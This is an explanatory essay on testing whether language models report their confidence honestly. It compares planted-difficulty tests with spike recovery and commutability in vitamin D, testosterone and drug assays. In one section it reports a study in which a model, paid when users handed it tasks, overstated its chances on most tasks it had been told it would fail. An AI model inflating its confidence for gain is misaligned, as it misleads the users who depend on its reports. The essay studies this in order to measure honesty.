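# Can Deliberately Planted Difficulty Validate Whether an AI System Reports Its Confidence Honestly?

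## What a confidence report claims and what planted difficulty could show

Large language models write fluently whether or not their answers are right, so users and evaluators often ask a model how likely its answer is to be correct. The model's reply, which may be a percentage, a score on a scale or a word such as "probably", is a confidence report. A confidence report is easy to check when someone has the correct answer, but people mostly want one when nobody does, as with an open conjecture in mathematics or a patient whose diagnosis is still unclear. A real unknown is a question like these, which comes up in use and whose difficulty nobody planted.

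Evaluators can get at part of the problem by planting a difficulty. They introduce a source of error or doubt on purpose, so they know where it lies and how confidence ought to respond. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, did this with puzzles about hidden objects. A pencil lies in a red, a white or a blue box, and the text rules out red and white, so the pencil must be in the blue one. Then the text loses one of its two exclusions. Now blue is only one of two live possibilities, and the right reply is that the pencil might be there. (A deletion of this kind makes a fair test if the full premises fix exactly one answer and the reduced ones do not, which is how Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define a missing premise.)

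The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. On the 150 complete puzzles it consistently expressed certainty, as it should have. On the 300 with too little information, it still expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. So even the simplest planted test gives three rather different results for one model, depending on how the evaluator asks.

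Suppose a better model passes in all three formats, with confidence that falls whenever a needed fact is gone and stays high when nothing is missing. Should a mathematician then trust the model when it reports 70% confidence in a conjecture that nobody has settled? The puzzle is uncertain because one sentence is missing, but no single missing sentence explains the uncertainty about the conjecture. Before we can ask whether success on the puzzle carries over to the conjecture, we have to decide what a confidence report is supposed to get right, and there is more than one possible answer.

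### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Discrimination is how well its confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, and a model can have either property without the other.

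The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ their mean stated confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ the share of them that are correct. The Brier score works answer by answer instead. With $p_i$ for the stated confidence and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is the mean squared error:

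$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect on both. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Take ten answers. The model states 0.9 for five of them and 0.6 for the other five.

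| Stated confidence | Correct | Wrong | Sum of squared errors | Gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |

The Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.225. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The AUROC compares each of the 6 correct answers with each of the 4 wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher score in 12 pairs and the same score in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

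If the model instead states 0.6 for all ten answers, the ECE drops to zero, because six of the ten are correct. The AUROC drops to 0.5, since every answer has the same score, and the Brier score gets slightly worse, at 0.24. By ECE alone the model is now perfect, although its confidence no longer separates correct answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the general form of this example. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows it happening in practice, with a correction that rescales a model's answer probabilities by a single fitted number. For one of the two models, Jais, the correction left a small calibration error because almost every question now had a confidence close to the model's average accuracy. The AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.60,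 little better than chance.

The Brier score has a property that ECE lacks. If an answer has probability $q$ of being correct and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest at $p = q$. Statisticians call such a rule proper: a forecaster who wants a good score does best by stating its actual estimate. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, chose the Brier score for this reason, and also because ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. The property only helps if the score is what the forecaster is after, though. A model that answers a customer is not usually working under a Brier score.

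### Three meanings of an honest report

Calibration measures how closely a model's reported confidence matches how often its answers are correct. A report is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence, even if that confidence is poorly calibrated.

Researchers commonly estimate internal confidence by putting the same question to the model many times and counting how often the answers agree. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with the question of who pushed Big Bird. Across repeated samples the model blames Elmo only often enough to justify "possibly", and yet each answer that blames him does so flatly. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, score this for a response with $N$ assertions $A_1, \dots, A_N$ as

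$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

where $\text{conf}(A_n)$ is the share of twenty further samples that support the assertion and $\text{dec}(A_n)$ is how decisive its wording sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the judgment of another language model. They then average within bands of internal confidence, so that a model cannot score well merely by being sure most of the time. On the averaged score 1 is perfect, and a model that sounds certain about everything lands near 0.5.

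Sixteen models had average faithfulness scores between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten datasets when the prompt did not mention uncertainty. With the best of several prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. These figures may overstate faithfulness, because Liu and colleagues set aside other measures of internal confidence after finding that they agreed poorly with the models' wording. Eikema and colleagues got higher scores by training each model on its own answers, with hedges added according to how often its samples agreed. This raised faithfulness on one set of factual questions from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 across three models.

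Neither the training nor the scoring of faithfulness required any correct answers. An evaluator could therefore check today whether a model's confidence in its answer to an unsolved problem is faithful, simply by sampling the model repeatedly. This check would not show whether the answer is correct. If a model has learned a popular falsehood and repeats it in 19 of 20 samples, a stated confidence of 95% is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

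Reports can also be calibrated but unfaithful. Suppose a model has internal confidence of 0.95 on half its questions and 0.25 on the other half, is right at those rates, and always states 60%. Its reports are calibrated because its overall accuracy is 60%, but each one differs from its internal confidence by 35 points. Trying to improve one property can damage the other. When Liu and colleagues applied two published calibration methods to GPT-4o-Mini, its faithfulness on a set of factual questions fell from 0.57 to 0.13 with one method and to 0.21 with the other.

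The remaining meaning concerns motive. A report can fail to match internal confidence out of habit, as when a small model writes "5" under every puzzle, or because the model is rewarded for reporting a different number. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) isolates the second case by telling a language model its true probability of success on each task, which rules out ignorance as an explanation. The model earns a fee whenever a user reads its report and then hands over the task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It rarely understated its chances, reporting high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete.

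Their mathematical analysis of a two-round version finds no equilibrium in which the agent reports honestly. If the user assumed every report was honest, she would attribute a failure to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without penalty.

The 56% seems to partly measure compliance with a role, because the model was placed in a game with fees. But the effect persisted on real mathematics questions, where the model had to estimate its own chances of being correct. Asked plainly, it averaged 82% confidence with 73% accuracy. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 points to 19, and the difference in mean confidence between its correct and incorrect answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. A single confidence figure would not distinguish how true an answer is from how firmly the model would defend it. A related study, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), asks models for a separate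 number for each alongside deceptive answers, and compares the two.

### What each planted test can reach

An evaluator who deletes a fact from a question knows how often any answer could be right. In the box puzzle with two boxes left, that is half the time. The test therefore provides evidence about calibration, but it doesn't reveal the model's internal confidence. With nothing at stake, it also provides little evidence about whether the model distorts its confidence reports.

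Planted difficulty has to change what the model can get right. In one part of *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) added warnings about possibly incomplete details to 500 medical exam questions without changing the questions themselves. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84% throughout, so a calibrated model's confidence should also have stayed steady.

Studies that damage a model's memory and leave the question intact are also relevant to calibration. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) starts with a model that answers easy questions correctly and confidently, then makes it uncertain about them, either by training it to forget what it had learned or by adding random noise to its attention layers. The paper uses the damaged model to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from internal activations whether an answer is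 correct, and applies the probe to the undamaged model on harder questions. The method therefore attempts to transfer from planted difficulty to natural difficulty. Even a good probe would not show what confidence the model would state if asked.

An evaluator can start to test faithfulness by altering the model's internal state directly and checking whether the report changes too. Mazzaccara and colleagues found twenty internal features of Qwen3-4B that were active when the model expressed uncertainty, and amplified them in cases where it had been wrongly certain. When the model answered in words, 32 of 34 errors became expressions of doubt. When it had the option to abstain, 30 of 82 became "I don't know". When it gave a numerical score, 1 of 241 moved below 5. The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the selection favoured features that push the model toward words like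 "might" and "could". The abstention result is better evidence that the features carry something like doubt in general, and the last result suggests that this model's numerical score has very little to do with that doubt.

An evaluator can write a low score into the model's reasoning and check whether the final report adopts it. This is a narrower test of whether the report is faithful to the written reasoning, which may or may not match the model's internal state. To detect distortion, the evaluator has to vary what the model stands to gain, as Arghal and colleagues did, while holding its knowledge fixed rather than withholding information.

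### Doubt from ignorance and doubt from the question

Planted difficulties also differ in the kind of doubt they create. Doubt is epistemic if it comes from what the answerer does not know, and aleatoric if it comes from ambiguity in the question or chance in the world, which more knowledge would not remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain this standard distinction by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases. They could look up "kichwa" in a dictionary, but nothing available before the toss would tell them how the coin will land.

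On this division, the puzzle with the deleted exclusion is aleatoric, because a model that had read every book ever written would still give the blue box a 50% chance. An open conjecture is epistemic, because it is true or false (or perhaps undecidable) and nobody has found the proof. The most convenient planted test therefore produces aleatoric doubt, while many of the real unknowns people care about involve epistemic doubt. A damaged memory produces doubt closer to the epistemic kind.

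The line between epistemic and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than this suggests. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that it breaks down for systems that hold conversations. If the model can ask "is it in the red box?", its doubt about the pencil becomes removable, and so epistemic. They also show that textbook definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Suppose a learner has narrowed things down to two hypotheses, one on which the answer is certainly yes and one on which it is certainly no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means how many remain. In experiments on image classifiers that they cite, numerical estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty correlated at between 0.8 and 0.999, so a score named for one kind may be measuring both.

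The box puzzle is still a poor stand-in for the conjecture, but the label alone will not tell an evaluator which planted difficulties resemble which real ones. Some direct evidence suggests that the kind of difficulty matters. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), missing information lowered a model's stated confidence by about 4.8 points, while conflicting information did not lower it noticeably. An evaluator who had tested only missing information would have concluded that the model lowers its confidence when evidence is poor.

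### Ordinary questions, and why evaluators plant difficulty at all

Planted tests are useful because stated confidence does not track accuracy well everywhere. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models. Stated confidence averaged 88%, while accuracy averaged 79%. Confidence and accuracy rose together, but the models were most overconfident on hard questions and were underconfident on easy ones.

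The best of the newer models in ConfidenceBench did better, but the worst did badly. The benchmark has 200 four-option questions and mainly uses the Brier score, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse than that. A quarter of the questions were about facts that no model could plausibly have, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the stronger models tended to state 25% even though they guessed right far more than a quarter of the time. They seem to have recognised a type of question and given the number that goes with it, which would be useful but not quite the same as estimating their chances of being right.

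The most pessimistic results come from *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026). Across 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, it found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in models trained to follow instructions, and a slight improvement in some models trained to reason at length. Agreement among repeated answers tracked accuracy much better. All the models were openly available and of modest size, which may partly explain the contrast with ConfidenceBench. Other work also suggests that confidence reports leave out information the model has. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence was usually somewhat better after the model had worked out its answer than before, but even then it did not seem to reflect everything that probes could read from the model's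 internal activations.

All of these studies need questions that have known answers but that a model sometimes gets wrong, and such questions are becoming scarce. A model that answers 98% of a 1,000-question benchmark correctly leaves only 20 errors, too few to show much about how it behaves when it is unsure. Writing harder questions takes expert time, and the answer keys need checking because a wrong key causes a model that is confident and right to be scored as overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (2026) systematically checks and revises Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions.

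One can instead test confidence on real unsolved problems and wait for the outcomes. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose a hundred unsolved problems from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. Thirteen problems were excluded, eight because they had already been solved and five because their wording was faulty. The model resolved nine of the other 87 (10%), against a mean stated probability of 62%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than it would have scored by stating 50% for every problem. Its probabilities were better at ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714, and it resolved those it had rated at 75% or more about three times as often as the rest.

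This is the closest anyone has come to testing the case that matters, but it required geometric analysts to judge the problems and computer-checked proofs to confirm the solutions. The result still depends on nine successes, some of them closely linked, and the standard error on that AUROC is about 0.1. Selecting problems that a model rates above 50% may also exaggerate its overconfidence, because this tends to favor problems it has overrated.

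A planted difficulty takes comparatively little effort to create, can be produced in any quantity, and has a known answer from the start. But the evaluator has to assume that confidence responds to planted difficulty as it would to natural difficulty. Laboratory chemists make a similar assumption when they add a known amount of a substance to a sample, called a spike, to check whether a method measures it correctly. They call a test material commutable if methods respond to it as they do to samples that contain the substance naturally. Blood serum with added vitamin D is not commutable for some methods.

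## Vitamin D added to serum, where assays misread a known amount

To check whether a patient has enough vitamin D, a laboratory measures 25-hydroxyvitamin D, the form that circulates in the blood after the liver has processed the vitamin. It has two versions with slightly different structures: D3, which comes from sunlit skin and most supplements, and D2, which comes from plants and a few supplements. The laboratory usually wants the total of the two in the patient's serum, the liquid that remains after blood clots. The true total is unknown, so the laboratory can't check a routine result against it. But it can add a known amount to the serum and see whether the reading rises by that much.

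### Spiking and recovery

The chemist splits a serum sample in two. One half gets a small volume of solvent containing a known amount of the substance, and the other half gets the same solvent with nothing in it. The same method then measures both halves. With $s$ for the added concentration, the recovery is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{with spike}} - m_{\text{without spike}}}{s} \times 100\%$$

Garnett, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of two vitamin D immunoassays*, give a typical case. A pool of serum read 35.4 nmol/L on Abbott's Architect analyser. They added 134.4 nmol/L of the D3 form, and the reading rose to 151.8. The recovery is (151.8 − 35.4) / 134.4, or 87%. (They also correct for the slight dilution that the solvent causes, which here makes a difference of less than half a point.)

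Chemists take a recovery near 100% to show that the method picks up all of the substance in this kind of sample. They check this because serum also contains proteins, fats, salts and close chemical relatives of the target. These are part of the matrix, and any change they cause in the reading is called a matrix effect. A method that is accurate in a clean solution may read low in serum because a protein binds the substance, or high because the assay's antibody also binds one of its relatives. The spike is in the same serum as the natural substance, so whatever interferes with measuring one should interfere with measuring the other.

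That last step is an assumption, and a little algebra shows how much depends on it. Suppose the reading is

$$m = a + b\,x + c\,s$$

where $x$ is the natural concentration, $s$ the added one, $a$ a fixed offset, and $b$ and $c$ the shares of each that the method picks up. Subtracting one reading from the other removes $a$ and $b\,x$, and the recovery is simply $c$. Patients have no spike in them, so their results depend on $a$ and $b$. A method that reads 10 nmol/L too high on everybody can therefore have a perfect recovery. More importantly, the recovery reveals $b$ only if $b$ and $c$ are equal, and no number of recovery tests can establish that they are.

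### The July 2005 exercise

The Vitamin D External Quality Assessment Scheme (DEQAS) sends human serum to laboratories every quarter and compares their results. In July 2005 its samples included one serum in three versions: one with 50.9 nmol/L of added D3, one with the same amount of added D2, and one with no added vitamin. The organisers had dissolved the vitamin in ethanol, so they added the same 0.7% of ethanol to the third version. *The anomalous behaviour of exogenous 25-hydroxyvitamin D in competitive binding assays* (Carter, Jones and Berry, 2007) gives the results by method. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

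| Method | Laboratories | Original serum (nmol/L) | Recovery of D3 | Recovery of D2 | Implied reading with D3 added (nmol/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid chromatography (HPLC) | 9 | 42.6 | 112.2% | 97.1% | 99.7 |
| Chromatography with mass spectrometry | 4 | 34.0 | 111.5% | 118.1% | 90.8 |
| DiaSorin radioimmunoassay | 53 | 39.2 | 82.1% | 83.3% | 81.0 |
| DiaSorin Liaison | 16 | 36.8 | 81.4% | 88.6% | 78.2 |
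| IDS OCTEIA | 16 | 47.3 | 78.8% | 56.4% | 87.4 |
| IDS radioimmunoassay | 21 | 36.4 | 54.2% | 29.1% | 64.0 |
| Nichols Advantage | 21 | 58.9 | 46.4% | 43.2% | 82.5 |

The first two methods separate the vitamin from the rest of the sample before measuring it. The other five are binding assays. In the competitive kind, vitamin from the sample competes with a labelled version for a limited number of binding sites, so less bound label means more vitamin in the sample.

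For example, the radioimmunoassay from IDS, a British manufacturer, gave 36.4 nmol/L for the original serum. With 50.9 nmol/L added, it should have given 87.3, but it gave about 64.0, which was 27% too low. Today's DEQAS rule, described in *Comprehensive Comparison of Three Automated 25-Hydroxyvitamin D Immunoassays*, requires at least 75% of a method's results to be within 25% of the target.

The natural conclusion is that this assay misses nearly half of the vitamin D in patients. But Carter and colleagues thought that neither calibration nor ethanol explained the low recoveries, and the table suggests why. Both halves of the comparison contained ethanol. An assay with a badly set scale should also have misread the original serum, where the IDS figure lies between the two chromatography figures. The Nichols assay is stranger still. On the original serum it read 16 nmol/L higher than HPLC,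 and with D3 added it read 17 lower. No single correction factor would fix both. (This is one serum, though, and the two chromatography methods themselves differ by almost 9 nmol/L on it.)

### A false alarm about patients

The DEQAS exercise lacked a set of sera with varying amounts of natural vitamin D, measured both ways. Horst (2010) made that comparison for a DiaSorin assay in *Exogenous versus endogenous recovery of 25-hydroxyvitamins D2 and D3 in human samples*. The assay agreed with chromatography on the 25-hydroxyvitamin D that volunteers had made in their own bodies ($b$ was close to 1, in the notation above), but it still under-recovered the added kind ($c$ was well below 1).

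So the poor recovery was misleading about patient samples, and acting on it would have done harm. Suppose a laboratory with 82% recovery had "corrected" its results by dividing them by 0.82. A patient whose true level was 45 nmol/L, and whose assay result was right, would have been told it was 55. Many laboratories call anything below 50 deficient, so the patient's deficiency would have been missed.

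The proposed cause is the way blood carries vitamin D. *Influence of Vitamin D Binding Protein on Accuracy of 25-Hydroxyvitamin D Measurement* reports that almost none of the vitamin is free. Most is tightly bound to a dedicated binding protein, which is so abundant that vitamin D compounds occupy less than 5% of its sites. A binding assay has to release the vitamin before measuring it. If added vitamin attaches to the proteins differently from vitamin already in the serum, the same release step may free a different share of each. Chromatography methods commonly use strong solvents that release all of the vitamin, which would explain why they measured the added amount correctly. Mass spectrometry laboratories seem to share this concern, since they let the labelled standard they add to each sample stand for a long time so that it can bind as the natural vitamin does.

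This explanation is plausible, but Carter and colleagues named no cause, and low recovery alone can't show where the added vitamin went. Spiked samples also may not always behave differently from natural ones. Garnett and colleagues tested two newer assays on both and thought the behaviour was similar. The Architect recovered only 37–40% of added D2, against 69–71% for Roche's Cobas. The Architect's low recovery correctly indicated a problem with patient samples. On those with more than 50 nmol/L of natural D2, its median error was −41%, against +20% for the Cobas. It would have classed four of the ten samples with 75–150 nmol/L of D2 as insufficient.

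The agreement is loose, however. In spiked samples, the Cobas appeared to miss 30% of the D2, but it read natural D2 samples too high. This may be partly because the comparison laboratory reported only one form of the vitamin for each sample, while the assays measured the total. The spike predicted which assay would do worse, but it poorly predicted the size and even the direction of the Cobas's error.

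Horst's reassurance has limits too, because an assay can be accurate on one group of natural samples and badly wrong on another. Pregnancy raises the amount of binding protein, which makes the vitamin harder to separate from it. *Adequate 25(OH)D moderates the relationship between dietary inflammatory potential*, a commentary on a study of pregnant women, cites an average error of about −44% for the DiaSorin assay in such women. At that error, a woman with a true level of 50 nmol/L would get a result of 28.

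### Good results on prepared samples, bad ones on patients

The opposite mistake also occurs. *Current 25-hydroxyvitamin D assays* compared five vitamin D assays. Most met a 9% limit on measurement uncertainty with quality-control materials but exceeded it with patient samples.

The clearest example comes from testosterone. INSTAND, a German organisation that runs quality surveys, normally sends laboratories pooled serum that has been spiked with hormones, stabilised with additives and preserved. In surveys in 2020 and 2021, it also sent fresh pooled serum with nothing added. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) compared results for both kinds with values from a reference method. With Siemens's IMMULITE reagent, testosterone results averaged 3.6% too low on the processed samples and 28.4% too low on the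 fresh ones. A laboratory using this reagent would have scored almost perfectly on the processed samples while giving its patients results more than a quarter too low.

The same surveys produced a false alarm. Beckman's Access reagent tended to read progesterone further from the true value on processed samples than on native ones, so laboratories risked a poor mark for a fault in the processed material. This case is weaker, because the difference exceeded the study's limit in only one of three surveys.

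Neither result isolates the effect of the spike, because the processed samples also contained stabilisers and came from different pools of blood, either of which could be responsible instead. Differences in concentration can also affect the gap between native and processed samples. For a Tosoh reagent, that gap was 30% at first but shrank to 15% when Vierbaum and colleagues kept only samples with mid-range testosterone levels, so about half of it seems unrelated to processing.

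### Commutability

The spiked vitamin D and the processed testosterone lacked commutability. The formal definition, in IUPAC's *commutability of a reference material*, involves two measurement methods. It considers how their results relate for the test material and how they relate for other specified materials, usually routine samples. The test material is commutable to the extent that the two relationships agree.

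Suppose method A reads 10% lower than method B on patient samples. A commutable material should also read 10% lower on A, so if the two methods agree on the material, it isn't commutable. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, stress that commutability is therefore a property of a material and a pair of methods together, never of the material alone. The same vial of serum can be commutable for one pair of methods but not for another. They also give an example from outside medicine, in which a laboratory tested a certified sample of hard coal with a quick method for volatile content that it had calibrated on other kinds of coal. The quick method gave a different result from the standard method because the certified sample wasn't like the coal the laboratory normally handled.

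An older way to test for commutability is to plot one method's results against the other's for a set of patient samples, draw a band that should contain 95% of such samples, and check whether the test material falls inside it. But an imprecise method widens the band, and Linsinger and colleagues point out that with enough scatter almost any material will pass.

Nilsson, Budd and colleagues (2018), in *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 2*, therefore compare biases directly. (IFCC is the international federation for clinical chemistry.) The bias here is the difference between the two methods, one of them ideally a reference method. Let $B_{\text{mat}}$ be the bias on the test material and $B_{\text{nat}}$ the average bias on native samples. The quantity of interest is

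$$D = B_{\text{mat}} - B_{\text{nat}}, \qquad u(D) = \sqrt{u(B_{\text{mat}})^2 + u(B_{\text{nat}})^2}$$

where $u$ is the standard uncertainty of each figure. Multiplying $u(D)$ by about 1.9 gives a margin on either side of $D$. The assessors choose a largest tolerable difference $C$ in advance. If the whole interval around $D$ lies between $-C$ and $+C$, the material is commutable for that pair of methods. If the whole interval lies outside, it is noncommutable, and if it straddles a limit, the result is inconclusive. With a limit of 8.8%, for instance, a difference of 5% with a margin of 6% settles nothing.

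The testosterone surveys made a similar comparison using ratios, subtracting the result for processed serum from the result for native serum. Results with the IMMULITE reagent were 0.716 of the true value on native serum and 0.964 on processed serum. The first is 25.7% lower than the second, well beyond the 15% limit that Vierbaum and colleagues had set for testosterone.

Much depends on $C$, which the data alone don't determine. Miller, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for Setting a Criterion for Assessing Commutability*, derive it from the total uncertainty acceptable in a patient's result. Wise, Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs)*, did this for vitamin D. They started from 13.6%, an estimate of the largest uncertainty at which a laboratory can still tell that supplements have changed a patient's level.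 They allotted three eighths of this, or 5.1%, to noncommutability. Since independent uncertainties add as squares, this leaves about 93% of the total for all other sources. They then multiplied 5.1% by √3 to get $C$ = 8.8%, because an error equally likely to lie anywhere between $-C$ and $+C$ has a standard uncertainty of $C/\sqrt{3}$.

Samples treated as native can themselves be spiked. Linsinger and colleagues were studying metals in blood, and few donors have high levels of cadmium or thallium. To cover the range, they included 22 samples of fresh blood that they had spiked themselves among their 42 "clinical" samples. This is understandable, but for those 22 the test compares one spiked material with another. It can detect the effects of freeze-drying and other processing, but would probably miss an effect that all spikes share.

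### What the vitamin D studies found

The Vitamin D Standardization Program, an international effort to make vitamin D results comparable, ran an assessment using serum from 50 individual donors. Camara, Wise and colleagues (2021) report results from 28 laboratories in *Assessment of Serum Total 25 Hydroxyvitamin D Assay Commutability*. After excluding eight donors with high vitamin D2, they applied the older band test, and at least one high-D2 material failed it on five of 11 distinct binding assays.

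The most telling failure involved a spike and affected mass spectrometry. One reference serum, which contained a large added amount of 3-epi-25-hydroxyvitamin D3, was noncommutable for half of the mass spectrometry methods. This variant is a mirror image of the ordinary form at a single point of the molecule. The two have the same mass, so a method counts both unless it separates them first. The spiked serum contained 26 ng/mL of the variant, while an ordinary reference serum from the same set contained 1.8 ng/mL. The weakness is real, but it would cause much smaller errors at everyday levels, so a recovery test with that spike would have exaggerated how wrong the methods were on most patients.

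Wise and colleagues later used the same 50 sera to assess new reference materials on 17 binding assays and nine mass spectrometry assays, this time with the difference-in-bias rule. None of the materials was shown to be noncommutable for any mass spectrometry assay, although some results were inconclusive. Among the 17 binding assays, however, a serum with high natural D2 was commutable for three, noncommutable for seven and inconclusive for seven. A serum pool from women in their third trimester was noncommutable for 12.

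But the pregnancy serum was unaltered. Its concentration of binding protein was 383 µg/mL, compared with 212 in a pool from women who weren't pregnant, because pregnancy raises it. The 50 comparison donors included no pregnant women, so "noncommutable" here means that pregnant women's serum behaves differently from other people's. For a laboratory with pregnant patients, this serum may be the most realistic material. Wise and colleagues blame the assays for responding to things other than vitamin D, which seems right. A laboratory therefore can't tell from a verdict of noncommutability alone whether to distrust the material or the assay.

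The choice of comparison samples can change whether a material is judged commutable. With all 50 donors in the older band test, every material was commutable on Abbott's Alinity assay. When Wise and colleagues removed the eight donors with high D2, the high-D2 material failed. The assay had misread those eight donors' samples too, and their scattered results had widened the band enough for the material to pass.

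### Native sera in routine surveys

Full assessments take a lot of work. *Impact of the manufacturing process on the commutability of erythropoietin control materials* calculated that an approximately 80% chance of correctly passing a commutable control material required 80 clinical samples, each measured three times, plus 40 measurements of the control material. Survey organisers use many batches a year for dozens of substances and can't do this for each batch.

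The INSTAND surveys offer an easier approach, which is to add a few native sera to a survey that is already taking place. Using so few sera loses some statistical power, but many laboratories measure each one on the equipment they use for patients. The work is still awkward, because without stabilisers the organisers have to send out the serum within 50 hours of the donation. In the hormone surveys, about 65% of laboratories measured the extra samples. Of 19 combinations of hormone and reagent, Vierbaum and colleagues judged two very likely noncommutable and four inconclusive.

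A second study, *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026), extended the approach to routine blood chemistry, including cholesterol, urea and creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function. The researchers added four native sera to a survey in May 2024 and collected nearly 400 results for each. Most differences between native and processed samples were within the limits. For creatinine measured with enzymes, none of the reagents they could compare showed a gap above 4.3%.

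Vierbaum and colleagues would have passed the creatinine material on those results alone, but they also examined seven processed batches that INSTAND had used between August 2023 and October 2024. With one of Beckman's creatinine reagents, the bias ranged from −2.7% to +0.3% on native sera but reached +23.9% on processed batches. Only three batches, all from one manufacturer, had this problem, and the May survey had used only another manufacturer's material. They conclude that commutability needs to be checked for each batch.

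Native sera did not always give steadier results than processed material. Results for the liver enzyme GGT varied a lot on native samples, probably because most of these donors had very little of the enzyme. A small set of real samples can therefore also be unrepresentative, and we can't safely attribute the whole gap for GGT to the processed material.

### Two ways to misjudge a confidence report

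An evaluator who plants difficulty for a language model can make both of these mistakes. Suppose someone deletes a necessary fact from a puzzle and the model still reports 90% confidence. It may be bad at detecting gaps in puzzles but still give sensible percentages for medical diagnoses. Rejecting it would then be a mistake like "correcting" the DiaSorin assay. Another model may lower its confidence whenever a fact is missing, because it has learned to recognize incomplete puzzles, but still report 90% for a conjecture with no visible gap. This case is like the testosterone survey and is probably more dangerous, since nobody has a reason to look further once a model passes.

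The batch problem also applies to AI tests. One set of puzzles may stand in well for real questions while another set, written by different people or with a different prompt, does not. Laboratories could discover such differences because they had real samples and a trusted method for measuring them. Drug laboratories also recheck samples from people who have taken the drug. An open conjecture has no equivalent of the reference method until somebody settles it, so any commutability check for AI tests has to start with real questions whose answers become known later.

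## Drug assays rechecked on samples from dosed subjects

A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that its tablet delivers about as much of the drug into the blood as the original. Volunteers usually take both tablets on separate occasions, and a laboratory measures the drug in their plasma, the liquid part of the blood. The laboratory must first validate its assay by showing that the results are accurate and repeatable. To do this, it adds known amounts of the drug to plasma from people who haven't taken it. It also includes spiked samples like these in every later run as quality controls, and rejects the run if too many of them give inaccurate results.

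Most drugs don't occur naturally in the body, so a laboratory that adds a known amount to plasma knows exactly what the assay should read. But plasma from someone who swallowed the drug also contains metabolites, the substances the body has made from it. Guideline M10 (2022) from ICH, the international council that aligns drug regulation across countries, lists several reasons why such plasma may behave differently from plasma the laboratory has added the drug to. The drug may attach to proteins differently, the sample may be uneven, the person may be taking other medicines, or a metabolite may turn back into the drug while the laboratory is handling the sample.

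### How a metabolite turns back into the drug

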